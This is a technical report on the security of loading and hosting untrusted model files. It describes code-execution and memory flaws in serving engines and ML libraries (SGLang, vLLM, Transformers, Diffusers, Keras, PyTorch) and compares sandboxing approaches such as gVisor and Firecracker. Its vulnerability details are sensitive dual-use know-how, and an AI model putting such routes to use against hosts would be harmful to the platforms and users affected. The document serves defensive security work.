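Neither report shows a token from one customer's tenant project opening another customer's models, so the published evidence suggests that separate tenant projects kept customers apart once their models were running. The outsider got in during the upload, while the model was still in a bucket that nobody had checked. Hugging Face Spaces had a similar security gap at the build step.

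### What Bedrock accepts

Amazon made Custom Model Import generally available on 21 October 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now generally available* (2024). Customers upload a model's files to their own storage and start an import job. Bedrock then runs the model, and customers don't have to manage a server.

AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* sets out the rules. As of August 2026, Bedrock accepted Mistral, Mixtral, Flan, GPTBigCode, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and several generations of Llama and Qwen. AWS doesn't present the rules as security measures, and most of them probably exist to make sure that models work. They still take away a good deal from an attacker:

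| Rule | Effect on a hostile upload |
|---|---|
| Weights must be in Safetensors format | There is no pickle to run |
| The architecture must be on the list | Bedrock can use its own code for the model and doesn't need Python files from the customer |
| The tokenizer must be one of 14 named types | The same applies to the code that splits text |
| Weights must be under 200 GB for text models, or 100 GB for multimodal ones | One import can use only so much storage and memory |
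| The context length must be below 128K | One request can use only so much memory |

AWS's *Submit a model import job* says that Bedrock detects the model's architecture during the import and checks that it is compatible. The page describes no other check on the model. It doesn't mention a malware scan, which would add little for Safetensors, or a test that each tensor's shape fits its data. The shape test would be more useful, though the software that reads the files may do it automatically.

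The customer also gives the import job a role, which is a set of permissions for reading the model from storage. AWS lets customers create a new role or reuse an existing one. A new role that can read only the model's folder is safer. If a hostile file took over the import job, a broad role would let it read much more of that customer's data, which is the same weakness *ModeLeak* describes. Even a broad role should keep the job out of other customers' storage if it covers only the customer's own account.

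AWS doesn't explain in its import instructions how it isolates one customer's import jobs and running models from another's. Bedrock's published rules about what a file may contain are much stricter than Vertex AI's, but that doesn't show that Bedrock isolates customers better.

The main drawback of Bedrock's approach is that it excludes many models. The list omits Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's own architecture, and Bedrock doesn't import embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. A company with a new architecture has to wait for Amazon to support it or use a service that runs customers' containers, such as Replicate.

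### Other hosts with similar rules

Google also has a service of this kind. Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights* describes how to deploy models from known families on its platform, with weights in Safetensors or `.bin` files. The contrast is therefore more between two products than between two companies.

Fireworks AI's *Custom Models* lists more architectures than Bedrock does, including Gemma and DeepSeek, and the same two weight formats that Google accepts. Together AI accepts only fine-tuned variants of architectures it already serves, although an earlier version of its service accepted arbitrary models. DigitalOcean's *How to Import Your Own Models (BYOM)* limits imports to Safetensors.

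Accepting `.bin` files is less safe than accepting only Safetensors, because `.bin` files are usually pickles. A host can open them fairly safely with PyTorch's restricted loader, or convert them in an isolated worker first. Fireworks doesn't say in its upload guide which loader it uses. Requiring Safetensors would be simpler and would add little work for customers, who can convert their models before uploading them.

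### What a weights-only service still has to read

The name "weights-only" is slightly misleading, because a language model can't answer questions with weights alone. The upload also includes a configuration file, tokenizer files and often a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text format used in the model's training. The serving engine, which loads the model and answers requests, has to interpret all of these.

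| Part of the upload | What the service does with it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors header | Reads each tensor's shape and position | The numbers don't match the data |
| Configuration | Builds the model from the stated number and size of layers | The model needs far too much memory, or the file refers to outside code |
| Tokenizer files | Loads the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | A malformed file triggers a bug in the parser |
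| Chat template | Evaluates the template for incoming requests | The template runs commands |
| Weights | Converts them to another precision or layout | The conversion reads or fills the wrong amount of memory |

Even when the architecture is restricted, some numbers in the configuration can vary. Bedrock, for instance, lets customers who trained a model from scratch change the number of layers, so it has to handle unexpected values. AWS substitutes its own values for one group of settings that helps Llama 3 models process long texts. This is the safest way to treat a setting whose correct value is already known, since a hostile value never takes effect.

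### Chat templates that run code

Chat templates are usually written in Jinja2, the template language that let an intruder run code on Hugging Face's dataset workers in July 2026. Bedrock accepts customers' own templates and applies them automatically to requests in chat format, according to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*.

In April 2026, CERT/CC warned that SGLang, an open-source serving engine, evaluated a model's chat template without a sandbox when reranking documents, or sorting them by relevance to a question (CVE-2026-5760). An attacker could put a hostile template in the metadata of a GGUF file, even one with normal weights, and publish it on a model hub. If someone loaded the model in SGLang, a reranking request could then run the attacker's code on the server.

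CERT/CC received no reply from SGLang's maintainers and knew of no patch. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* dates the fix to 29 April, nine days after the warning, and gives 0.5.11 as the first safe version. SGLang now uses Jinja2's sandbox for these templates, which blocks their access to the Python functions that run commands.

AWS doesn't say in its template guide whether Bedrock uses such a sandbox. Nothing suggests that it doesn't, but customers can't check. Even in a sandbox, a template can contain loops, so a service also needs to limit each template's running time. A stricter host could ignore uploaded templates and use its own for each architecture, but customers who had trained a model on a different conversation format would then get worse answers. This is probably why Bedrock and Fireworks both allow custom templates.

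### An engine that ignored its own setting

vLLM, another open-source serving engine, lets an operator forbid it to run code from a model's repository. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes how two parts of vLLM ignored this choice (CVE-2026-27893). The developers had written permission to run remote code directly into the support for two model families, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5. A malicious repository could therefore run its Python code even though the operator had switched remote code off. Versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 were vulnerable.

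Two earlier fixes for the same kind of problem had missed these lines. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807* reports that one of the earlier flaws let a repository's code run while the server was starting, before it received any requests. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* evidently describes the third flaw under a different number, and lists two Red Hat commercial products as affected when they load these models.

Operators had relied on one setting, which vLLM's developers had to repair in several places. A service that hosts customer weights can add a simpler protection by deleting every Python file from an upload and preventing the engine from downloading missing files, so there is no code to run if the setting fails. Bedrock's short list of architectures would also have helped, because neither of the two model families is on it.

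SGLang had a similar problem with file formats. In July 2026, CERT/CC described six more flaws in the engine. One of them (CVE-2026-15976) let SGLang fall back on unrestricted pickle loading when it updated a model from `.bin` files in a repository. No patch existed when CERT/CC published its note. A host that accepts only Safetensors, and enforces this before passing files to the engine, wouldn't expose that code to an upload.

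### Leftover data in GPU memory

Another vLLM flaw required only a very large tensor in the upload, with no code or template. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) traces it to the step that expands quantized GGUF weights into ordinary numbers. vLLM correctly reserved memory for the whole tensor, but the routine that filled it stored the number of elements in a 32-bit variable, so any count above about 2.1 billion wrapped round to a wrong value.

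If a tensor had 5 billion elements, for example, the routine would fill only about 705 million and leave the other 4.3 billion untouched. The reserved memory hadn't been cleared, so the untouched part still held whatever the GPU had last stored there. On a shared server, that could include data from other users' requests. vLLM then used this mix of new and old data as the model's weights without reporting an error.

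OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) lists versions from 0.5.5 as affected and 0.23.1rc0, a test release, as the first with the fix. The severity score of 5.3 out of 10, well below the 9.1 for Ollama's leak, seems fair because here the attacker would have to infer the leftover data from a badly damaged model's answers. OSV doesn't describe anyone doing this.

A host can block this route by refusing files that need the faulty step. Bedrock doesn't accept GGUF, Google Cloud doesn't accept quantized models for its custom-weights service, and Fireworks AI doesn't support the quantization section of the configuration file. These limits were probably meant to avoid compatibility problems, but they also keep untrusted files from reaching some of the more error-prone code in a serving engine. Fireworks can still quantize a model itself, starting from a format it supports.

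Together AI runs uploaded models on dedicated machines, and Fireworks does the same with uploaded adapters. A leak on these machines would return only the uploader's own data, as long as the provider clears each GPU's memory before giving the GPU to another customer. Bedrock runs imported models on demand, and AWS doesn't say in its import instructions whether models from different customers can share a GPU.

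## Research machines that load third-party checkpoints

Researchers often have to load whatever models people have published because they are studying those models, whereas a cloud host can refuse models that don't fit its rules. They may load them in a notebook (an interactive document that runs code) or in a script on a cluster that a whole department shares. Some scripts work through a long list of repositories overnight.

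These programs usually run under the researcher's own account, so code hidden in a checkpoint can do whatever the researcher can. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* lists what an attacker might collect, including login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, research notebooks, training data and model weights. At an AI company, those weights could be unreleased. Many clusters also give a researcher the same home folder on every machine, so hostile code that changes a start-up file there can run again wherever the researcher next logs in.

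According to Pluto Security, HiddenLayer reported a malicious repository in May 2026 that had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole login keys and browser data, but users had to run a script to start it, so there were probably far fewer victims than downloads. With the flaws described next, loading a model could be enough to run malicious code.

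### A configuration file that could fetch code

When `trust_remote_code` is off, as it is by default, researchers expect the transformers library to run only code already installed. CVE-2026-4372 let a model's configuration file bypass this restriction.

The library copied every entry in that file into its own settings, including private ones meant only for internal use. One private setting determined which code was used for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. If its value was the name of a repository on the hub, the library downloaded and ran the Python code there without checking `trust_remote_code`. The developers had protected only the public version of this setting.

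The flaw affected only installations with the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's range is probably right, because its researchers traced the faulty code to a change first released in 4.56.0.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, so probably far fewer machines were exposed than the first figure suggests. But Pluto Security argues that people tend to install `kernels` on GPU machines, which often hold valuable data and credentials, and many research clusters fit that description.

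Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security reported the flaw. It made two changes:

- **Configuration files:** The library now ignores two dangerous private settings if they appear in a downloaded file. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted settings, because a blocklist can miss some.
- **Code downloads:** The library now requires `trust_remote_code` for attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. This is the stronger change, because it applies however the repository's name got into the settings.

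The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in an item about routine repairs, without giving its severity. The CVE entry came out 81 days after the fix, and around that time vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly downloads. Ollama had handled its memory leak in much the same way, and in both cases administrators had little reason to upgrade quickly.

Transformers 5.3.0 was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-5241, the bypass that also threatens evaluation workers. The bypass involved the configuration of LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. Arawa's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists research notebooks among the environments at high risk. GitLab lists 5.5.0 as the first safe version.

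### Five ways past the check in Diffusers

In July, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described three CVEs in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. They let a repository run code without the user's permission. Hugging Face had fixed them in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April, so the report was a warning to people who hadn't upgraded.

Some of these models need their own Python code to connect their parts. Diffusers looked for such code while downloading a model, and stopped if the user hadn't allowed it. But it decided which code to load in a later step, and the two steps could disagree:

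- **CVE-2026-44827:** Even if the user hadn't asked for custom code, the later step looked for a file with a certain default name and ran it. The check didn't recognise that file as custom code. The model could then work normally, so the user would notice nothing.
- **CVE-2026-45804:** The library downloaded and checked the configuration first, then fetched the other files in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository in between could add code. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, so an attack would catch few downloads unless the repository was popular.
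- **CVE-2026-44513:** This number covers three variants. In one, the user took the model from one repository and its code from another, and the library checked the wrong one. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, and the check didn't run at all.

Zaban and Shani attribute all five routes to a gap in time between checking and loading. That fits the second CVE well, but loading from a local folder involves no such gap. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains the third CVE better. The check was part of the download function, so any route that skipped the download also skipped the check. The fix moved the check to a function that all such code has to pass through.

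The local-folder variants matter for clusters, where someone may download a model once to shared storage for many jobs to use. Such a copy can look safer than a fresh download, especially if the machines that load it have no internet access. The table shows where the lack of internet access would have helped.

| Flaw | First safe version | Would loading a local copy offline have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
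| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 5.3.0 | Yes, unless the attacker's code was already on the machine |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers 0.38.0 | Probably not, if the copy included the attacker's file |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers 0.38.0 | Yes, because nothing could change between two downloads |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers 0.38.0 | Only if the code had to come from the hub |

### What the remote-code setting is worth

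`trust_remote_code` depends on the library's developers checking it at every point where outside code could enter. Developers missed several of these points in Transformers and Diffusers, and vLLM's developers also missed some. Leaving the setting off is still sensible because it blocks code that a repository ships openly, which takes no skill to exploit, but it does not justify loading a stranger's model on a machine that holds credentials.

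Some developers misunderstand what the setting does. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 600 online discussions and found people who thought it only allowed a library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a repository.

Pinning is also a useful precaution for anyone who turns the setting on. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers sometimes read one version of a repository's configuration and then fetched a newer version of its code. The owner of a trusted repository, or someone who had taken over the account, could add malicious code and remove it soon after. Transformers prints a warning when it downloads new code but runs the code anyway, so nobody would see the warning in time during an overnight job.

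Most repositories that ship code are probably harmless. Siddiq and colleagues searched such repositories on Hugging Face for known signs of malware, and about 7 percent matched. But more than four-fifths of the matches came from a rule that identifies a 3D graphics format, and the team found no clear evidence of hidden malware. The search recognised only known patterns, so it can't rule out a new or carefully disguised attack.

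### Settings labelled safe

Digregorio and colleagues found the six flaws in Keras and Skops while testing whether settings advertised as safe are actually safe. After reviewing how five popular frameworks and five hubs share models, they chose these two tools because both are advertised as securely loading a complete model, both structure and weights.

In Keras, the flaws let model files bypass "safe mode", which is on by default. One of the researchers' files called a Keras function that turned safe mode off while the model was loading. Keras also did not apply safe mode to older HDF5 files, and it did not warn the user.

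Google's security team declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability to fix, telling the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3. The fix helps users, but it is safer to plan as if safe mode were not a security boundary.

Skops asks users to review a list of the unfamiliar types in a file before loading it. Two of the flaws let a file show the user a harmless entry and then use something else, so even a careful reviewer would have approved it. Skops fixed both in version 0.12.0. The third flaw was in a feature that writes descriptions of models. If a file wasn't a valid Skops archive, the feature opened it with the pickle-based library joblib. Since version 0.13.0, users have had to allow this explicitly.

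Several weeks after the CVEs became public, the researchers uploaded their test files to Hugging Face with the company's permission. The hub labelled the files for the first two Skops flaws "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the survey was about security. Each person saw four short scripts, rated how comfortable they would feel running them, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

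| Script | Average comfort (out of 10) | People worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, unrestricted loading | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, restricted loading | 7.0 | 13 |

Safe mode blocks some attacks, so it is reasonable to feel more comfortable with it on. Worryingly, though, only 8 respondents still saw any risk of code execution with it on, and half of them were cybersecurity specialists. Almost half of the respondents also didn't mention this risk for PyTorch's unrestricted loading, where a pickle file can run code by design.

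Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the word "safe" may explain why the Keras setting had more effect. But they told participants that the restricted PyTorch script needed a separate definition of the model, possibly from shared code, which may have made them more cautious. They recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for researchers in general.

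### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's restricted loader, called "weights-only" mode, imports only functions on a short approved list. Users can add functions that a model needs, but they then have to judge for themselves whether those functions are safe.

PyTorch's weights-only mode is a much stronger protection than a scanner, but it has had serious flaws. In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code even in this mode. Version 2.6 contained the fix.

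A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, affected versions before 2.10.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) attributes it to two mistakes in the loader, which let an instruction meant for dictionaries (Python's tables of names and values) act on other objects and didn't check that the stated size of the weights matched the data in the file. Either mistake could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code. The size mismatch resembles the one in Ollama, and a list of approved functions can't prevent it.

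Research machines may keep such flaws for a long time because changing a library's version can change an experiment's results. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. An otherwise well-maintained machine with PyTorch installed from those packages could have the flaw.

Other libraries can also switch off PyTorch's weights-only mode. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a library for analysing text, explicitly disables it because flair's models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list of allowed functions. A researcher who loads a model through flair gets unrestricted loading, even after upgrading to a version of PyTorch that restricts it by default, and may never see the line of code that removes the restriction.

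Avoiding pickle altogether is difficult for anyone who needs a wide range of models. In March 2025, about 45 percent of the popular Hugging Face repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined contained a pickle file, and 21 percent offered no other format. Some fine-tuned language models come as Safetensors but include a separate pickle with their training settings. Researchers who only want to run such a model usually don't need to open that file.

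### PickleBall's lists for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which creates a separate list of approved functions for each library. The tool is based on the idea that a genuine model file needs only the functions that rebuild that library's models. A malicious file has to call something else, such as a function that runs system commands.

To make a list, PickleBall reads the library's source code without running it:

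1. It starts with the definition of the model that the library expects to load.
2. It finds the types of object the model can contain, then the types those objects can contain, and so on.
3. It records which types a file may import and which functions a file may call while rebuilding them.

The second list is much shorter. For flair, PickleBall permitted 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. When PickleBall loads a model, it replaces anything outside the lists with an inert placeholder. The model can still work if it never uses the placeholder. If it does use it, PickleBall stops with an error. This helps with files that contain leftovers from training, such as details of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusted the weights).

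Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 legitimate models from 16 libraries. PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked all 84 malicious files. PickleBall loaded 201 of the legitimate models (79.8 percent), while weights-only mode with its standard list loaded 157 (62.3 percent). The whole difference came from five libraries:

| Library | Models tested | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
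|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

For most libraries, PickleBall offered no advantage over PyTorch's built-in loader. It was very useful for flair and PyAnnote, but much less useful for the two YOLO libraries, whose files often refer to the same function by different names. It makes sense to try weights-only mode first and use PickleBall for models that fail to load.

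PickleBall is fast enough for routine use. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading took a median of 1.75 percent longer than with a comparable unrestricted loader. Preparation takes more work, because the team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. A research group with an unusual library might have to do the same.

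PickleBall's perfect result on malicious files also has limits, because none of the files was designed to defeat it. All but two came from existing collections, and the team made those two to get past scanners. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

### How research institutions isolate this work

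Pluto Security advises organisations to load models in isolated containers with no outbound connections, no access to the host's credentials and very limited file access. It is unclear how many research institutions do this. Siddiq and colleagues studied the protections that hubs provide and deliberately excluded sandboxes that users set up themselves. In their survey, Digregorio and colleagues asked how people felt about loading models, but not where they loaded them. Neither study examined the rules at universities, national computing centres or AI laboratories.

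NIST's TrojAI server is a well-documented example from a public research institute. But NIST built it to test other teams' programs, so it provides little evidence of how researchers at NIST or elsewhere usually open checkpoints.

Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions and shared models, relies mainly on the isolation of its online notebooks, according to Digregorio and colleagues. Loading a model there keeps it away from files on a researcher's laptop or cluster account, but doesn't protect a token or private dataset added to the same notebook.

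A container on a cluster doesn't necessarily provide this much separation. Singularity, the container software that NIST used for TrojAI, normally makes the user's home folder available inside the container, because clusters use it mainly to package software. A researcher who loads a checkpoint this way may still expose every key in that folder. A second account for untrusted models, with no keys and no access to project folders, would greatly reduce the possible loss and would need only the file permissions that clusters already have.

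## Ways to isolate a parsing worker, and what they cost

A separate user account keeps hostile code away from a researcher's own files, but the code still shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. Programs use system calls to ask the kernel for services such as opening files and reserving memory. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in any one could let an attacker take over the machine. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places the common defences on a spectrum by how much of this work they move out of the host's kernel.

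### From a restricted process to a separate machine

The lightest option is an ordinary process that gives up most of its rights before it opens the file. On Linux, seccomp blocks system calls the program doesn't need, and Landlock limits the files and network ports it can use. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a sandbox for code that AI agents run. To escape, an attacker who controls such a process still needs a kernel bug reachable through the remaining system calls, or a mistake in the list of permissions. Wang and Zheng don't try to defend against kernel bugs, and recommend a microVM when hostile tenants share a machine.

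A worker in an ordinary container makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in that kernel or in the container software, or a careless setting such as a shared folder. A program that only reads headers needs very few system calls, so running it outside a container with a tight seccomp filter could expose less of the kernel than a typical container does. A service can also apply the filter inside a container.

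gVisor handles most system calls in a second kernel, an ordinary program that sits between the container and the host. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, counted 211 system calls that gVisor offered to applications, while gVisor itself used only 55 of the host's. An attacker has to break gVisor's kernel and then find a way into the host through that much smaller set. As gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) notes, seccomp filters still restrict the sandbox after an attacker has taken it over.

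A microVM has its own full Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate it from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM and provides its devices, to get out. *SideKernel* (2026) gives this as a reason to run untrusted code in microVMs. Amazon's monitor, Firecracker, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for the widely used QEMU, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Less code generally means fewer bugs to find. Firecracker is also written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors.

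On a dedicated physical machine, the attacker shares no kernel or virtual machine monitor with other customers and has to reach them over the network. This also removes some subtle leaks. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that gVisor sandboxes started from the same image may use the same stored files, which can let one sandbox learn about another by timing its own access to them. But a dedicated machine does not protect against stolen credentials, which the intruder of July 2026 used to move between Hugging Face's machines. Many "dedicated" cloud machines are actually virtual machines on shared hardware.

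### What each barrier costs

| Barrier | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | About 5 ms added (Wang and Zheng) | None measurable in a database test |
| Ordinary container | 1.01 s to create and remove (Young and colleagues) | 24% lower throughput in the same database test |
| gVisor | 1.12 s to create and remove (Young and colleagues) | Slower file and network operations |
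| MicroVM | Under 125 ms to boot | Under 5 MiB of memory, plus what the inner system uses |
| Separate cloud machine | About a minute | A whole machine's memory and processors |

The microVM figures come from AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*. The one-minute figure for a cloud machine comes from one developer's experience with DigitalOcean, described in jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021).

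These start-up times don't show that microVMs start faster than containers, because AWS stopped timing when the microVM's first process began, while Young and colleagues also counted Docker's preparation and clean-up. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs both, in which microVMs start more slowly and need more memory than containers.

gVisor's cost depends heavily on what the worker does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations and access to memory already in use cost nothing extra. Intercepting a system call takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a normal call, according to gVisor (2021), so a parser that makes 1,000 calls would lose less than a millisecond. Opening files is much worse. Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long as in an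 ordinary container, and loading Python packages usually took two to four times as long.

gVisor has become faster since 2019. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that sequential file reads cost about 20 to 40 percent more, and that opening a network connection takes an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds. A converter that opens a few large files and mostly does arithmetic should therefore run well in gVisor. A Python script that starts afresh for every upload will suffer more, although Young and colleagues cut package loading times by 40 to 70 percent by storing the packages inside the sandbox.

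The stronger barriers also reduce the number of workers that fit on a machine. DSec, the sandbox system DeepSeek uses to train and test AI agents, has run 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on a single machine. Most of these sandboxes sit idle while a model generates its next action, whereas a converter keeps its processor busy, so a conversion service would fit far fewer workers on each machine. DSec also creates more than 5,000 sandboxes a second across about 160 machines, so even a large hub should be able to start a new worker for each upload.

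MicroVMs may also protect other users from a file that consumes a lot of memory. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found in tests that ordinary containers slowed down as their neighbours requested more memory. Firecracker microVMs were slow just after starting but then held steady.

DeepSeek also combines barriers by running its containers inside virtual machines. For a service with many customers, this works best if each virtual machine holds only one customer's jobs, so that a container escape doesn't expose other customers' jobs.

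### Why GPUs make isolation harder

Firecracker doesn't support GPUs. AWS ruled out all accelerators when it released the software, and *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) still lists GPU support as missing. A service that needs a GPU can use a container with NVIDIA's toolkit, whose flaws let Wiz escape to the host at Replicate. It can also give a full virtual machine its own GPU, as NIST did for TrojAI, but then an expensive processor goes unused whenever its worker is idle.

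Most parsing doesn't need a GPU. GPUs speed up the many multiplications involved in running a model, but header readers and pickle scanners do hardly any arithmetic. Format converters mostly copy tensors from one layout to another, and simple quantization adds a few calculations per weight, so a CPU can handle all of these tasks. The main exceptions are quantization methods that run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most.

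A service can therefore convert an untrusted file to Safetensors in a microVM without a GPU, and send only the new file to its GPU machines. Those machines should still check the new file's header, because an attacker might control the converter that wrote it. DeepSeek's system similarly keeps its trusted GPU servers and its sandboxes on separate networks, and requests can pass between them only through one controlled entry point.

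### Limiting what the worker has

Hugging Face's Safetensors converter and dataset workers both had credentials, but a parser rarely needs any. A separate program can use a token to download the file, then pass the bytes to the parser.

Some software won't run without a credential. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a setup for AI agents in which the microVM holds only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real credential in requests to approved servers. An attacker in the microVM can't copy the credential but may still be able to misuse it by sending requests that the proxy allows, so a parser with no credential is safer.

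The parser also doesn't need a network connection once it has the file. Firecracker can provide a direct channel between the microVM and the host, so the service can collect the result without giving the microVM network access.

A service should destroy each worker after it has opened one file. For short tasks, DeepSeek instead reuses prepared containers after a best-effort clean-up. Huang and colleagues rate this option lowest of their four for isolation. Reusing containers saves start-up time, but anything the clean-up misses could affect the next job. A service can avoid most of the wait by starting workers in advance and using each one only once.

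The parser's result also needs checking. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can split a job into stages with different permissions, so that the stage with access to private data has no network. But they warn that it doesn't inspect the data passing between stages, so an attacker who controls one stage can send hostile data to the next. A parser should return its result in a small, rigid format, and a separate process should reject anything that doesn't fit. That process also reads hostile data, so its code has to be very simple. It shouldn't accept a pickle, for example, or reuse the library that the attacker exploited.

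### Safer parsers

Rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language removes most out-of-bounds reads and memory corruption, unless the programmer bypasses the checks, as in Ollama's unchecked slice. A file can still crash the parser, use up its memory or exploit features that work as designed, such as pickle's function calls and HDF5's links to other files.

A hub can also avoid parsing on its own servers by having each visitor's browser fetch and display the header. If the file exploits a bug, the attacker ends up in the browser's sandbox, which is designed for hostile content and doesn't hold the hub's credentials or other users' private files.

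This moves some of the risk to visitors. A hostile file might crash the browser tab, and web code in a tensor name could run in the visitor's logged-in session if the page didn't treat the name as plain text. The hub also can't trust results that browsers send back, since an attacker can alter their own browser to report anything. To get reliable model sizes for its search filters, the hub has to read the headers itself. Scanning and conversion also have to stay on the server, because other people rely on the results.

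### Isolation tests on three platforms

*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope isolate the applications they host. These applications run their developers' code by design, so the study doesn't measure the platforms' own scanners or converters. Its results are still useful to anyone who runs a converter on one of these platforms, as several developers do on Hugging Face Spaces.

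The researchers had no inside access to the platforms. They wrote a chatbot that ran whatever a user typed as a system command, and deployed it privately on each platform. They used the chatbot to examine its own privileges, settings and network, record traffic, and create test secrets to see how the platform handled them.

All three platforms use Kubernetes. The researchers looked for known ways to get from one application to another, including poor network isolation, exposed Kubernetes account tokens and unsafe shared folders, and found none. This is encouraging, particularly for Replicate, where Wiz had crossed from one account to another in 2024. But the researchers don't report trying to break out of a container, so the result is only weak evidence about flaws like those in NVIDIA's toolkit.

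Isolation between users of the same application was much weaker. Their requests could share a container and its logs, and none of the platforms deleted temporary files between sessions. An attacker who took over an application could therefore target its next users, as HiddenLayer feared could happen with Hugging Face's converter. An automated search of more than 970,000 public applications found 1,442 places where a user's input might run as code and allow such a takeover. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and confirmed 83.

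All three platforms also let applications connect to any address through the standard web ports. That makes sense for general hosting, but a developer who runs a converter there can't rely on the platform to stop stolen data from leaving.

Logs could also leak data. Any Hugging Face user could read the running logs of any public Space, although the website showed the log button only to the Space's developers. On Replicate, a reader needed a long random identifier. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications that might write secrets to their logs, checked 500 of them, and confirmed 94. Hugging Face fixed several of the reported problems and paid the researchers $2,369, but it had not fixed the log exposure when they wrote. Until a platform fixes this, a hosted converter's error messages shouldn't include tokens or any contents of private files.

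### A worked example: reading GGUF headers

Suppose a hub wants to show the metadata and tensor list of every GGUF upload. The service needs only the part of the file before the weights, though this can be several megabytes because it often includes the tokenizer's whole vocabulary. Assume that an attacker takes complete control of the parser by uploading a file that exploits a memory bug.

In configuration A, the parser runs inside the hub's web application, in an ordinary container that stays up for weeks. The container holds a password for the database behind the model pages and a token that can read private models. It can connect to the internet and to the cloud metadata service.

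Configuration B divides the work:

1. A fetcher on another machine holds the token. It copies the first 32 MB of the file without interpreting them and sends them to a new microVM.
2. The parser runs in the microVM, which has no network connection and no credentials. It can only write its result to a channel leading to the host.
3. A separate checker accepts only short plain-text names, whole-number dimensions and known precision types, up to a fixed total size.
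4. The service saves the result under the model name from the original upload, whatever the parser returns. It deletes the microVM after ten seconds at most.

| What the attacker holds | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' private models | All that the token can read | None |
| Credentials | The token, the database password and probably the machine's cloud identity | None |
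| Network access | The internet and internal services | None |
| Later uploads | Can read them and change their results | None |
| Model pages | Can change any of them | Can put false but well-formed details on the attacker's own page |
| Processor time | Until someone notices | Ten seconds per upload |
| What still protects the host | The container | The microVM |

The false details in configuration B are a minor problem. An attacker could make a 70-billion-parameter model look like a 7-billion-parameter one, but uploaders can already put misleading descriptions in a valid file. Other programs should treat the numbers as unverified claims from the uploader, especially when deciding how much memory to reserve.

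The checker can't stop an attacker from hiding data in the tensor names and reading it later on the public page. In configuration B the attacker gains very little from this, because the microVM contains only the attacker's own file and standard software. The time limit matters because attackers also want free computing power. Gu and colleagues found 43 hosted applications with code for mining cryptocurrency, and some attackers mined while the platform was still building the application. The hub would also need to limit uploads per account, or an attacker could get ten seconds of computing from each of many uploads.

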